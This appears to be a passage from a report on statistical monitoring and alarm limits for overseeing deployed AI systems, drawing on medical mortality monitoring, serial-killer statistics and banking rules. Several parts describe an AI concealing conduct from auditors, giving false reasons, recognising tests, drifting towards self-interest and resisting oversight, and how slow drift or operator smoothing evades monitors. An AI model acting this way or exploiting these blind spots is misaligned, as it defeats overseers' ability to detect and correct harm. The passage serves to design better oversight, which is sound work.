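The error rates in this section hold only if the overseer chooses the limit before seeing the data. In a year of normal operation, the hypothetical system's worst day will usually have about 130 harmful decisions. An overseer who chooses the limit afterwards can set it at 128 and raise an alarm, or at 135 and report no problem. Neither result is much evidence about the system, because the count influenced the choice of limit.

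Deciding the response before an alarm also lets the operator and the overseer discuss the harm from each kind of mistake fairly calmly, because nobody yet knows whom the response will inconvenience. Once the count has reached 139, the operator knows exactly what a suspension will disrupt this week, while the excess outcomes are still only a statistical estimate. Someone can always argue for waiting another day. A published schedule, such as the Basel multipliers or card networks' limits on merchants' fraud, leaves less room for that argument. The Basel Committee acknowledged in 1996 that its test was limited and imperfect, but preferred it to relying purely on judgement.

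Dai and colleagues would make such arrangements a condition of giving an AI system more autonomy. Limits would then be set when the operator most wants something from the overseer, and so has a good reason to agree to strict ones.

A limit chosen in advance can still be wrong, so it needs a trial without penalties. Besides the traffic-light test, the new Basel rules include a test that compares the profits and losses implied by a bank's risk model with those from its main pricing systems. Several trading desks had trouble passing it, and the European Commission concluded that their failures did not necessarily come from faulty models. The EU will therefore use the test only for monitoring until the end of 2029. The Bank of England has proposed extending its monitoring period from one year to three, so that it has enough data to check the limits before they affect how much capital banks must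 hold. An overseer of AI could run a similar trial for a few months, recording what each alarm would have triggered and whether the investigation found anything. After the trial, any new limit should apply only to data collected after it is set.

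## What an alarm proves

An alarm shows that a count has risen further above its baseline than it usually would by chance. Someone still has to find the cause, because withdrawing a software update won't fix a rise that came from a change in the customers. Health-care statisticians and drug regulators call such an alarm a signal, meaning a reason to investigate that does not by itself establish a cause. The statistician David Spiegelhalter stressed in evidence to the Thirlwall Inquiry (2025), a British public inquiry into the deaths of babies at the Countess of Chester Hospital, that a monitoring system "cannot say why something has happened".

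### Six explanations for a raised rate

Suppose wrongful refusals by the invented claims system have risen from 100 a day to 150. There are at least six possible explanations.

| Explanation | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | An unlucky run of days | Keep counting, and allow for the number of metrics watched |
| Data error | A new logging program records some complaints twice | Recount from the original records |
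| Mix shift | More customers send complex claims | Compare the rates for each kind of claim |
| Changed environment | A hospital database that the system consults is out of date | See whether the old version of the system does equally badly |
| Fault | An update makes the system misread one form | Run the same claims through the old version |
| Misbehaviour | The system has learned to refuse valid claims to keep payouts low, and gives false reasons | Change details that should not matter and see whether the decision changes |

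Health-care investigators tend to work down a list like this from the top. Chance and clerical mistakes are common and easy to check, while an inquiry into someone's conduct is slow and can ruin an innocent person's career.

Deaths at the Countess of Chester Hospital show why chance is the first explanation to consider. Its neonatal unit recorded 1, 3, 3, 2 and 3 deaths from 2010 to 2014, then 8 in 2015. Spiegelhalter put the probability of 8 or more deaths in a year in an unchanged unit at about 0.8%, which he considered low enough to justify an internal investigation. But the UK has about 150 neonatal units, so chance alone would produce a jump of this size in about one of them every year.

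Data errors are also more common than outsiders expect. Spiegelhalter led the statistical team for an earlier inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary, and found seven sets of mortality data, no two of which agreed. The disagreement did not matter there because Bristol's death rate was so far above that of the other 11 centres, but it might matter for a rise from 100 to 150.

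### Harold Shipman's patients

Mortality monitoring is the closest precedent for catching a harmful agent by its outcome rate. Harold Shipman was an English family doctor who murdered patients, most of them elderly women, from the 1970s until his arrest in 1998. A public inquiry identified 215 confirmed victims and 45 probable ones. Shipman signed many of the death certificates himself, so anyone who reviewed a single death saw that an old person had died at home and that a doctor had explained why.

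Spiegelhalter, Grigg and colleagues (2003), in *Risk-adjusted sequential probability ratio tests*, asked when statistics could have exposed him. They took the deaths of his patients aged 65 and over between 1979 and 1997 and applied a version of Wald's sequential test. Spiegelhalter explained to the Thirlwall Inquiry that the expected number of deaths came from death rates in the surrounding community, adjusted for the age and sex of Shipman's patients. To test whether a doctor's patients are dying at twice the expected rate, the score after O deaths, when E were expected, is

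O·ln(2) − E

The alarm level depends on the error rates that the overseer will accept. The strictest level shown in Spiegelhalter (2024), *Witness Statement of Professor Sir David Spiegelhalter*, allows a one in a million chance of each kind of mistake, which requires a score of about 13.8. If patients die at exactly twice the expected rate, the score rises by 2·ln(2) − 1 = 0.386 for every expected death. There is also one excess death for every expected one, so the alarm comes after about 36 excess deaths. This is close to Spiegelhalter's own result for Shipman, an alarm in 1985 after around 40 deaths.

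*Shipman's statistical legacy* (Spiegelhalter and Best, 2004) counts 196 of Shipman's 260 confirmed and probable victims as still alive when the alarm would have sounded. It describes a woman killed in January 1986 as the 65th victim, which implies more than 40 deaths before the alarm, perhaps because the test did not cover all his patients.

However, the date of the alarm is uncertain. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that it would have come in 1985 or in 1997, only a year before Shipman's arrest, depending on the source of the data and on whom they compared him with. Nobody was collecting the figures at the time, and the researchers already knew which doctor to examine. An overseer would have had to pick him out from about 27,000 doctors.

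### The eleven other doctors

The Shipman Inquiry commissioned Paul Aylin and colleagues at Imperial College London to test this kind of monitoring. They ran CUSUM charts on the deaths of patients of 1,009 family doctors from 1993 to 1999. Even after adjustment for patients' ages, death rates varied more than 30-fold between doctors, so the researchers widened the alarm limits to allow for differences between patients that they could not measure. Twelve doctors, including Shipman, crossed the limit, and according to Spiegelhalter the other 11 crossed it before he did.

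The chart would have flagged Shipman late because of how it was designed. In the early 1990s he had about ten more deaths a year than expected, and by 1998 nearly 40, according to Thomas in *Could maths have caught Shipman?*. On the researchers' scale these were 1.7 and 6.6 standard deviations. The chart was designed to detect a rise of four standard deviations. A CUSUM subtracts half the rise it is designed to detect, in this case two standard deviations, so ten extra deaths a year would tend not to accumulate. Murdoch (2024), in *Witness Statement of Edile Mohammed Nur Murdoch*, estimates that this chart would have flagged Shipman about 18 months before anyone raised concerns. A more sensitive chart would have flagged him sooner, but it would also have flagged more innocent doctors.

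Five of the other 11 worked in West Sussex, where local health officials investigated them (Billett, Kendall and Old, 2005, *An investigation into GPs with high patient mortality rates*). The officials first adjusted more finely for age and sex, which left death rates between 45% and 139% above the county average. They then looked at where the patients had died. About 37% of the deaths were in nursing homes and similar private institutions, compared with 22% across the county, and the share was largest for the doctors with the highest death rates.

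Two experienced doctors then read the case notes for 153 of the 159 patients whose death certificates the five doctors had signed. In 114 cases, at least one reviewer would have signed the certificate too. In the other 39, neither was sure. The patient's history pointed towards the certified cause of death in only 23% of these 39 cases, compared with 84% of the rest. But only one of the 39 files contained adequate information about the final illness or most recent care, so the reviewers' doubts seemed to reflect poor records. Billett and colleagues found no evidence of bad care and concluded that the five simply had many nursing-home residents on their lists.

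That is probably right, but the investigation could not exclude other explanations. Busy doctors leave thin notes, but a murderer might too. The reviewers knew which doctors they were judging. Billett and colleagues also did not know how many nursing-home residents each doctor looked after, so they could not calculate how many deaths to expect among them. They acknowledge that nursing-home care can itself be poor, so a high death rate may be unacceptable even when the mix of patients explains it. The investigation of five doctors cost several thousand pounds.

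Eleven of the pilot's twelve alarms apparently had innocent explanations, and the twelfth was caused by a serial killer. An investigator could not have told which was which from the chart alone. Spiegelhalter and Best therefore recommend such charts as a screening tool, followed by a cautious investigation in several stages.

### The conviction of Lucia de Berk

A Dutch court gave the nurse Lucia de Berk a life sentence in 2003 for murdering patients, and another court cleared her in 2010. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (Gill, Fenton and Lagnado, 2021) gives the figures that convinced people of her guilt. On one ward of a children's hospital in The Hague, 8 of 1,029 shifts included a suspicious incident, and de Berk was on duty for all 8. The statistician Henk Elffers combined this with her record on two wards of another hospital and calculated that the probability of her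 being present at so many incidents by chance was one in 342 million.

If incidents fall on shifts at random and a nurse works one shift in seven, the probability that eight incidents all fall on her shifts is (1/7)⁸, or about one in 5.8 million. This is correct if the list of incidents is complete and nobody drew it up with the nurse in mind. But Gill and colleagues argue that de Berk's presence itself led medical experts to call an incident inexplicable, and hence suspicious.

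A few changes to such a list can greatly change the probability. If investigators had overlooked four similar incidents on other nurses' shifts, the nurse would have been present at 8 out of 12, and the probability of at least that many by chance would be about one in 20,000. If two of her eight incidents were also ordinary medical emergencies, she would have been present at 6 out of 10, and the probability would be about one in 940.

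Elffers also multiplied together the probabilities for the separate wards, which makes a long career look suspicious. If a nurse had an ordinary result on each of 20 wards, one that half of all nurses would equal or exceed, the product would be about one in a million.

Even when chance has been ruled out, a high death rate during a nurse's shifts can have a cause other than murder. Dotto, Gill and Mortera (2022) studied the case of Daniela Poggiali, an Italian nurse accused of killing a patient, and pointed out that fewer patients die at night. A full-time nurse works most of her hours at the times when most deaths occur, so the death rate is higher when she is present than when she is absent, even if she does nothing wrong.

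Finally, a nurse can be probably innocent even if very few innocent nurses would show the same pattern of deaths. Suppose that 10 nurses in ten million are killers and all of them show the pattern, while one innocent nurse in 100,000 shows it too. About 100 innocent nurses would then show the pattern, so someone who accused every nurse with it would be wrong about ten times out of eleven.

The judges at de Berk's appeal in 2004 wrote that calculations of probability played no part in their verdict. Gill and colleagues think that the raw counts had already persuaded both the judges and the medical experts. Toxicological evidence about one death then made the others look like murders. The judges at the retrial rejected that evidence and said that medical errors had shortened patients' lives.

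The Royal Statistical Society later commissioned guidance on such cases, *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* (Green, Gill and colleagues, 2022). It identifies the central difficulty as not knowing whether anyone has committed a crime, let alone who did. It warns that investigators' expectations can unconsciously affect what they look for, how they classify what they find and what they disclose. It recommends looking for evidence against the favoured theory as well as for it, and temporarily withholding potentially biasing facts from some of the people involved. For example, a doctor could classify deaths without knowing who was on duty.

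Green and colleagues also describe a 1988 American trial in which an epidemiologist put the odds of nurse Jane Bolding's record arising by chance at one in 100 trillion. The judge acquitted her because the statistics showed at most that she was at the scene.

The same precautions apply when investigating an AI system. If reviewers suspect the latest update and reread only the refusals made since its release, they will find wrongful ones that nobody had counted. They should instead receive a mix of decisions from before and after the update, with the dates and version numbers removed.

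### Running the same cases again

Investigators can often replay an AI system's inputs through the previous version of the model and compare the results, provided that the operator has stored each input, the model version, its instructions and whatever its tools returned. No equivalent test was possible in Shipman's case, because nobody can find out what another doctor would have done for his patients on the same afternoon.

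A fair test runs a random sample of all claims through both the old and new versions. If investigators replay only the 150 claims that the new version wrongly refused on one day, the old version will probably do better even if it is no safer overall, because that sample consists entirely of the new version's failures and leaves out other claims on which the old version would have failed. At these rates, the fair test needs about a million claims, on which the old version would make about 100 wrongful refusals and the new one 150, a difference of just over three standard deviations.

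Replay works less well when the system acts through tools or holds a conversation. A database may return different results than it did last week, and a customer who had received a different first answer would have written a different second message.

A holdback avoids both problems. The operator leaves a random share of customers on the old version after releasing the new one, so both versions run under the same conditions at the same time. With 10% of traffic held back, a week of the invented system's decisions would look roughly like this.

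| Cause of the rise | Harmful decisions by the new version | Harmful decisions by the old version |
|---|---|---|
| No rise | 630 | 70 |
| The new version | 945 | 70 |
| Users or environment | 945 | 105 |

The gap between 70 and 105 is more than three standard deviations, so a week is usually enough to tell whether the new version is responsible. With half the traffic held back, two days would be enough. With 1% held back, the figures for the week would be 7 and about 10, which are too close to tell apart reliably. A larger holdback also means that more people go without whatever the new version does better. Assignment has to be random, because volunteers for the new version may send different claims. People should also confirm the flags, since a classifier's accuracy can differ between versions.

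The operator can also roll everyone back to the old version. If the update caused the rise, rollback stops the excess at once, which is a good reason to do it before the diagnosis is complete when the harm is serious. But rollback gives weaker evidence of the cause. After a false alarm, the count will probably return to about 100 the next day whatever the operator does, so an unnecessary rollback will seem to have worked. If the harm is mild enough, the operator can preserve the comparison by keeping a small random share of traffic on the new version.

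### Mixed causes and intent

Replay and holdback work best when only one thing has changed. But the operator may update the model in the same week that a supplier changes a database. The daily number of harmful decisions could then depend on both changes in combination.

| | Old database | New database |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 100 | 100 |
| New model | 100 | 150 |

The model's developers can show that their update does no harm with the old database, and the supplier can show the same for its database with the old model. Restoring the old version of either component would bring the count back to 100. Investigators can find this out only by testing all four combinations of old and new components, and with ten simultaneous changes there would be 1,024. An operator can avoid much of this work by making one change at a time and recording the date of each.

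Dai and colleagues note that when a generative AI system's performance declines, the cause is often unclear, and could be a drift in the data or prompts, a hidden breach of a constraint, or a kind of failure absent from the training data. Feng and colleagues suggest that hospitals use a cause-and-effect diagram, a standard quality-control tool that groups the possible causes of a decline along branches. They also advise the monitoring team to join the hospital's mailing lists to hear about new treatment policies before they affect the figures.

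Even after investigators establish that the new model is responsible, they may not know whether it has a fault or is misbehaving, since a misread form and a hidden preference for low payouts can lead to the same refusals. One way to investigate is to replay the claims with small changes. If the model refuses a claim but approves it when the file includes a note that an auditor will read the decision, a misread form is no longer a good explanation.

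A negative result is much weaker evidence. Models can often recognise a test, and a model that conceals its conduct from auditors might also conceal it from investigators. Its written reasoning may help, but could be incomplete or misleading.

The overseer can stop the harm without establishing intent, because a mistake and deliberate misbehaviour both justify withdrawing the new version. Intent matters more for deciding when the system can return. If the model misread a form, the operator can correct the error, test the correction and resume. If the model has been giving false reasons for its decisions, the overseer should also doubt its other decisions and the tests it passed before release.

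### A graded response

A response needs stronger evidence if it would do more harm when the alarm is false. Health-care monitoring often has two levels. Spiegelhalter described an alert, for a result that chance would produce about one time in 40, and an alarm, for a result well outside normal variation. An alert would generally lead to an internal investigation, and an alarm perhaps to a central one. An AI system allows more steps, because an operator can restrict it or replace it with an earlier version. The steps for the invented claims system might be as follows.

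| Response | Evidence needed | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Closer sampling of decisions | One daily count of 117 or more, the yellow zone | Some reviewers' time |
| Formal investigation | A CUSUM alarm, with no data error found | Investigators' time |
| People take over one kind of claim | The excess is mostly in that kind of claim, and risk adjustment does not remove it | Slower decisions for some customers |
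| Rollback | A holdback or replay points to the new version, or the harm is too serious to wait | Loss of the new version's improvements |
| Suspension | The rate stays above the acceptable limit after rollback, or the system has concealed its conduct, or a single catastrophe occurs | Loss of the whole service |

An overseer can estimate how sure to be before taking one of these steps. If each harmful decision costs $1,000, a rise from 100 to 150 a day costs an extra $50,000 a day. If a rollback would lose improvements worth $10,000 a day, it is worth doing once the overseer is more than 20% sure that the new version is responsible. If the operator has deleted the old version, and suspending the service would cost $45,000 a day after allowing for the harm it normally does, the overseer would need to be more than 90% sure. Keeping an old version ready to run therefore lets the overseer act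 on much weaker evidence.

Investigations also need a deadline. At 50 excess outcomes a day, 1,500 will occur during a month spent looking for an innocent explanation. A sensible rule would be to move to the next response on the list if an alarm is still unexplained after a week and the count has not returned to normal.

The overseer should make the response to each level compulsory. Spiegelhalter says in his witness statement that hospital units are capable of "considerable self-deception" about emerging problems, and that decisions on further action cannot be left to local discretion. Murdoch, who chairs the group developing a signal system for maternity care in England, gives the same reason for making responses there automatic. She also warns against presenting a signal as a cause for concern when it is only a prompt for a rapid assessment. People will more readily accept a compulsory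 first step if it is a routine check and not an accusation.

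## Gradual change that never produces a spike

If the rate of harmful outcomes rises slowly enough, it may never set off the alarm needed to start an investigation. A software update can change the rate overnight, but a database that slowly goes out of date or repeated small rounds of retraining may add only a little harm each week. An alarm that compares each day with the days just before it then has almost no difference to detect.

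### A rise of 0.1 a day

Suppose the invented system's expected count rises by 0.1 harmful decisions every day, from 100 to 136.5 after a year. The overseer compares each day's count with the average of the previous 30 days. Those days lie 15.5 days in the past on average, so the trailing average lags behind today's expected count by

0.1 × 15.5 = 1.55

This gap of about 1.6 never grows, because the average rises at the same pace as the count. Random variation in the daily count has a standard deviation of 10. With an alarm limit three standard deviations above the trailing average, the overseer should expect about one alarm during the year, compared with about 0.7 if nothing had changed. An investigator who compared the day of the alarm with the month before it would probably attribute the alarm to chance. By the end of the year, the rate has risen 36% and the system has produced about 6,700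 excess outcomes.

A fixed baseline, which an overseer sets once from a reference period and changes only by an explicit decision, makes the rise visible. Take the CUSUM aimed at a rise from 100 to 120, whose running total of evidence sets off an alarm at 6.9. On day t the expected count is 100 + 0.1t, so the average score is

0.1823 × (100 + 0.1t) − 20 = 0.01823t − 1.77

This is negative until day 97, when the expected count reaches about 110, and until then the total keeps falling back to zero. After that the daily gain itself grows by 0.01823 a day, so u days later the total is about 0.01823u²/2. It reaches 6.9 when

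u = √(2 × 6.9 / 0.01823) ≈ 27.5

The alarm therefore comes around day 125. By then the excess is 0.1 × 125²/2, or about 780, compared with 73 for a sudden rise to 120.

This calculation ignores random variation, which tends to trigger the alarm earlier because a run of bad days can push the total over the limit while the average score is still slightly negative. On average, the alarm probably comes after closer to three months and 400 to 500 excess outcomes. A CUSUM designed to detect a rise to 105 raises the alarm sooner. Its average score turns positive on day 25, and the same calculation puts the alarm at about day 78, after roughly 300 excess outcomes.

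No method can do much better than that. *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021) covers processes that keep changing after the change point. Detection works well only if the accumulated evidence grows faster than the logarithm of time, and a steady rise above a fixed baseline easily meets this condition. In the example, the evidence after t days is about t³/60,000, which reaches 6.9 on day 75. Even an overseer who knew the exact shape of the rise in advance would therefore need about 75 days to detect it.

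The choice of baseline matters more here than the choice of chart. Even the simple limit of 130 on single days would probably trigger an alert within four months, provided the limit stayed at 130.

### Fixed and adaptive baselines

Overseers who use an adaptive baseline, continually re-estimated from recent data, usually do so because systems and their surroundings constantly change in harmless ways, and fixed limits can then produce repeated false alarms.

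Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, demonstrated this with five simulated AI agents that learn from one another. Each ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and kept a database of answers. There were 50 questions, 40 with permanent answers and 10 whose correct answers changed from time to time. In each round, an agent asked another agent five questions. If an agent had not been assigned a changing question, it could learn the latest answer only by asking another agent. Agents that never replaced old answers fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than guessing. Agents that did replace them were much more accurate, but their behaviour never stabilised.

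To monitor the group, the researchers compared the agents' answers to the same questions at different times and reduced the differences to one number per round, which they plotted on Shewhart charts. When they calculated the limits from rounds 100 to 300 and kept them fixed, the chart gave repeated alarms afterwards, although the agents were only learning. When they recalculated the limits from the latest 200 rounds, the number mostly stayed within them.

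Helm and colleagues also prove that if the monitored number shifts by some amount and stays there, an adaptive chart's chance of raising an alarm returns to exactly what it was before the shift once every observation in its moving window comes from after the shift. The chart measures how far the latest value lies from the window's average, in units of the window's standard deviation, and adding the same amount to every value leaves that distance unchanged. Switching to a CUSUM does not solve the problem if its baseline comes from the same moving window, because it can then use only the evidence it gathers while the window is filling with values from after the shift.

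In the running example, suppose the daily count jumps from 100 to 120 and the baseline is the 30-day trailing average. The gap between the count and the baseline is 20 on the first day, about 10 after two weeks and zero after 30 days. An alarm set three standard deviations above the average has about a three in four chance of going off during that month. If it does not, the 20 extra harmful decisions a day become part of the baseline.

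Gradual change remains visible against a fixed baseline. *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) tested agents whose behaviour drifted without any single action breaking a rule. Checks on individual actions found no violations, but an agent's distance from a baseline recorded when it was first authorised kept growing, and within 258 steps this measure had revealed every kind of drift tested.

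Helm and colleagues describe a trade-off between tolerating legitimate learning and catching slow harm. A chart with a fixed baseline catches slow harm, but it also raises an alarm whenever legitimate learning moves the system far enough. A chart with an adaptive baseline adjusts to legitimate learning, but it adjusts to slow harm in the same way. Under their assumptions, an agent that turns harmful slowly enough can change the behaviour of the whole group while an adaptive chart raises hardly any extra alarms. Their theorem covers these two kinds of chart. They conjecture, but have not proved, that no monitor can avoid the trade-off.

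The proofs assume that while nothing is wrong, successive observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. The researchers acknowledge that their own simulation violates this assumption, because learning kept moving the values. The absorption result also requires a shift that changes only the average, because a change in the spread could still alter the alarm rate. In the simulations with language models, all the agents used the same model and could talk to any other agent. The researchers also calculated each round's number using data from later rounds, which an overseer watching a live system would not have.

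The trade-off is probably milder for an overseer who counts harmful outcomes. The simulation's measure picks up any difference in behaviour, so learning and sabotage can look alike. A claims system that improves should make fewer wrongful refusals, so learning alone would not trigger alarms against a fixed baseline for confirmed wrongful refusals. A change in the mix of claims could still raise the count, but risk adjustment can correct for much of that. Total refusals are harder to monitor because they may rise as the system learns to recognise more invalid claims.

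### When the decline begins before the baseline

A fixed baseline is only useful if the system was working properly during the reference period. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) studied a case that had no such period. Three language models each had 30 conversations of 100 turns, in which they kept track of something such as a budget or the stock in several warehouses. In every turn, the model received new events and a question with an exact answer.

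When the models worked from the whole conversation so far, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even when the questions didn't get harder. In the easiest conversations, accuracy from turn 21 onwards was between 10% and 14%. The same models scored between 82% and 86% on those turns when they received a verified summary of the current state instead of the conversation.

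Şenol then tested standard detectors, including the CUSUM, on conversations in which the difficulty changed at a scheduled turn. The alarm limits were meant to keep false alarms to at most 5% of conversations without a scheduled change. But accuracy collapsed from the first turn in those conversations too, before any detector had a reference period. For most versions of the accuracy monitor, no limit met the 5% target. Detectors that watched other measures of quality caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes within 33 turns.

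The verified summaries removed the early collapse, but the detectors still did badly. A CUSUM on accuracy, developed on one model, caught 6 of 18 scheduled changes in the second model and 1 of 18 in the third. A revised version that took its baseline from the first 30 turns caught 13 to 15 of 18 in each model, but gave false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged conversations with one of them. It also needed the correct answers, which the overseer of a deployed system usually lacks. A version that used only the logical coherence of the model's reasoning caught 5 to 8.

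Some measures improved as the models failed. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 61% to 8% over the conversation, while the similarity between its repeated attempts at the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A model that has settled on the wrong stock level can still reason from it consistently.

Şenol also calculated how much a single conversation can reveal. If accuracy falls by δ, a test on the latest W turns from m conversations can detect the fall reliably only if

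δ ≥ (z_{1−α}·σ₀ + z_β·σ₁) / √(mW)

σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of a single right-or-wrong answer before and after the fall. The first z value depends on the permitted chance of a false alarm and is 1.64 for 5%. The second depends on the required chance of detection and is 0.84 for 80%. If accuracy starts at 80% and the window is 20 turns, the smallest detectable fall is 24 percentage points with one conversation, 10 with six and 5 with eighteen. Checking after every turn, while keeping the same overall chance of a false alarm, raises the smallest detectable fall with one conversation to 38 points.

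Pooling conversations therefore helps only if the overseer lines them up by turn number. A daily total would stay level, because every day has a similar mix of early and late turns, but a plot of accuracy against turn number would show the collapse. Şenol also suggests asking some questions again without the conversation history and comparing the answers.

The models in this study were much weaker than the best available, and the questions were too easy for the experiment to work on a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The collapse may therefore be smaller or happen later in current systems. An overseer who takes the baseline from a system's first weeks still runs the same risk if the decline begins on the first day.

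### Measuring drift in a model's disposition

Repeated updates may also change a model's general tendencies before any harmful outcomes appear. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) proposes measuring these changes with a fixed set of questions. Kaplan uses "disposition" to mean a stable tendency, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

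The main tests used 30 questions about self-interest, to check whether the model would decline resources or access its task did not require, and 30 about whether it would accept being stopped or modified. Each of these 60 questions had six wordings. Another 35 prompts were plainly harmful requests that the model should refuse. A second language model classified the answers as aligned or not aligned, and drift was the change in the share of aligned answers.

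Kaplan put every question to each model twice and compared the two sets of answers to see how much the result varied by chance. Kaplan then created drift of known strength by training two small open models further on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share with subtly harmful answers from none to all. The models trained only on correct answers served as the reference, which separated the effect of harmful content from that of additional training.

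The smallest drift the test would detect 80% of the time varied by model and subject. These are Kaplan's figures, in percentage points, for comparisons that showed little or no drift.

| Model | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning before it answers | 2.5–3.2 | 5.2–5.7 | 11.1–14.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning switched off | 6.5–8.0 | 8.6–8.7 | 21.7–23.3 |
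| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.3–10.8 | 7.6–11.3 | 19.6–20.5 |

A model could therefore start complying with one more in every ten harmful requests, and the test might well not detect it. Detecting a drift half as large takes four times as many questions. A better classifier would help little, because the classifier accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variation, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers.

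A single overall score would not have revealed the change. In a preliminary run on seven kinds of behaviour, training on harmful answers lowered the overall aligned share by 2.6 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 8.2 to a rise of 2.4. The score for self-interest fell by about 18 points and the score for acceptance of oversight by about 16, though the second figure was borderline. Even if both falls were real, they would lower an equally weighted average of the seven scores by only about 5 points, which is within the margin of error. Kaplan chose these two subjects after seeing the results, so he wrote new questions for the main tests. Those tests confirmed a 12-point fall in the self-interest score but showed no clear fall in acceptance of oversight while reasoning was on.

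Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, found the same problem when monitoring the quality of AI replies. A monitor of the overall score never detected a mild decline confined to one topic, even when a strong AI judge scored 30% of the replies. Separate monitors for each topic detected it with the same amount of scoring.

Reasoning can also hide a drift. When three quarters of the training answers were harmful, Qwen's self-interest score fell by only 1.2 points with reasoning on, well within the noise. With reasoning off, it scored 30 points worse. An overseer who tests only the default setting could miss a change that appears when the operator shortens the reasoning to save money.

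Kaplan produced each drift in one round of training, so the study does not show how well the instrument tracks a slow change. Detection would also depend on which version the overseer uses as the reference. If a model became one point worse each month, the difference from the previous month's version would always stay below a three-point detection limit. The difference from the original release would reach that limit after three months.

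### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to freeze the baseline. Legitimate changes can then set off alarms that the overseer has to investigate, and the overseer may gradually stop taking alarms seriously. A frozen baseline can also become too high. If the hypothetical system improves from 100 harmful decisions a day to 80, a later return to 100 will not set off an alarm if the baseline is still 100. The overseer therefore needs to lower the baseline after a lasting improvement.

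The method of counting has to stay the same too, since a classifier that grows more lenient can hide a real rise in harm. Li guards against this with a fixed set of human-labelled examples, which the current AI judge regularly rescores. A change in the monitored system cannot affect these examples, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. The method correctly identified a silent change of judge version in all 60 test runs, and a switch to stricter instructions in 110 of 120. By comparison, repeating an ordinary significance test on recent scores gave false alarms in 75% of streams where nothing had changed. Li's method also needs human labelling and additional scoring. The whole monitoring system cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge score every reply, or 21% in a less sensitive version.

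An overseer can also compare results over several time spans. *MOSS* (Nesen, Kanmanth Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that the American retailer Target uses for product recommendations. A language model scores how relevant each recommendation is, and every four hours the monitor compares the latest results with the past week's. To catch slow erosion, it also compares the past week with the past 30 days, and gives a warning if the share of poor recommendations differs by 10 percentage points. But the midpoints of those two periods are only about 11.5 days apart. If the share of poor recommendations rose steadily by 0.8 points a day, or 24 points a month, the gap would stay at about 9 points, just short of a warning. Nesen and colleagues say that the engineers chose the limits by judgement, and that the detection delay and false-alarm rate still need testing.

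Longer spans work much better for the rise of 0.1 a day.

| Comparison | Expected gap in the daily count | Standard deviation of the gap | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today with the previous 30 days | 1.6 | 10.2 | 0.15 |
| Latest 7 days with the latest 30 days | 1.2 | 3.3 | 0.35 |
| Latest 30 days with 30 days a quarter earlier | 9 | 2.7 | 3.4 |
| Latest 30 days with the same days a year earlier | 36.5 | 2.8 | 13 |

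The quarterly comparison first becomes possible after four months, which is about the same as the simple estimate of the detection time for the CUSUM aimed at 120. The yearly comparison removes seasonal patterns and makes the change unmistakable, but by then the system has caused about 7,800 excess outcomes. Each additional comparison also adds false alarms, and the yearly one requires the operator to have kept records in the same form since last year.

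A cap on cumulative excess outcomes limits the harm directly. Software engineers use a similar cap, called an error budget, for failures in online services. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed, the budget is the remaining 0.1%. Google's *How to alert on SLOs*, a guide to alarms for such targets, recommends alerts based on how fast the service is using up its budget, rather than waiting until it runs out. According to Splunk's *Burn rate alerts*, one standard alert goes off when a service uses 2% of a 30-day budget in one hour, which is 14.4 times the pace that would make the budget last the full 30 days.

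The overseer of the invented system might allow 1,000 excess outcomes a year, with a warning at 500. The slow rise would trigger the warning on about day 100 and reach the cap on about day 141. The yearly total for an unchanged system has a standard deviation of about 190, so chance alone would trigger a warning in about one year in a hundred. However, the cap requires a very accurate baseline. If the true rate in normal operation is 102 a day and the overseer believes it is 100, an unchanged system will appear to cause 730 excess outcomes a year. An estimate from 30 days of data could easily be wrong by two outcomes a day.

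A cap also needs a rule for periods when the rate falls below the baseline. Six months at 95 a day would produce about 900 fewer harmful decisions than the baseline, and an overseer who subtracted these from later excess would let the system cause almost twice the permitted excess later in the year. The next year's cap should still use the original baseline, because otherwise 136 harmful decisions a day would count as normal. The cap is too slow to be the only alarm, since a jump to 150 a day would take 20 days to reach it. Someone also has to state openly how many additional people the system may harm before it stops, which operators and regulators may both prefer to avoid.

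A change in users cannot affect results from fixed test questions like Kaplan's. But detecting drifts of five points in the noisier models would take 50 to 140 questions on each subject. Scores for the same unmodified model also differed by up to about three points between servers, so the operator should keep the original model and run it alongside the current one each time. AI judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 for how much they resembled a test. Questions that looked more like a test showed no less drift in this study, but a model that deliberately behaved well when tested could still avoid detection. The method also cannot detect drift on subjects that nobody thought to include.

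Finally, the overseer can require explicit approval for every change to the baseline. Hospitals already treat such changes as a matter for judgement, and NHS England's (2019) guide advises health-service staff on when to recalculate a control chart's limits. Approval takes time, and alarms based on the old baseline continue until someone decides.

Approval can also become a formality. If the overseer of the invented system reviewed the baseline every quarter, each request would be to accept about nine more harmful decisions a day, perhaps with a plausible explanation. After four approvals, the baseline would be about 136 a day. Every request should therefore show the change since the first baseline as well as since the last one, and name the person who accepts it. The approver should be outside the team that runs the system, since that team has an interest in a higher limit.

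## Operators who manage the reported rate

An alarm on an outcome rate works only if nobody adjusts the count to avoid triggering it. This fourth premise of the argument for a tripwire is hard to satisfy, because the operator usually compiles the statistics and has the most to lose from an alarm.

Strategic smoothing means shaping the reported rate so that it stays within the limit without a matching fall in harm. Suppose the claims system's reported count falls from 150 wrongful refusals a day to 100. If engineers corrected a form that the system was misreading, 50 fewer people a day lose money. If a faulty logging program lost a third of the complaints, the count is wrong, but the error is unintentional and would have occurred whatever the limit was. In slow drift, the count changes because the harm does. If the operator is smoothing the count, there are still 150 wrongful refusals a day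 and the reported figure depends on the limit, so many detection methods look for signs of that dependence.

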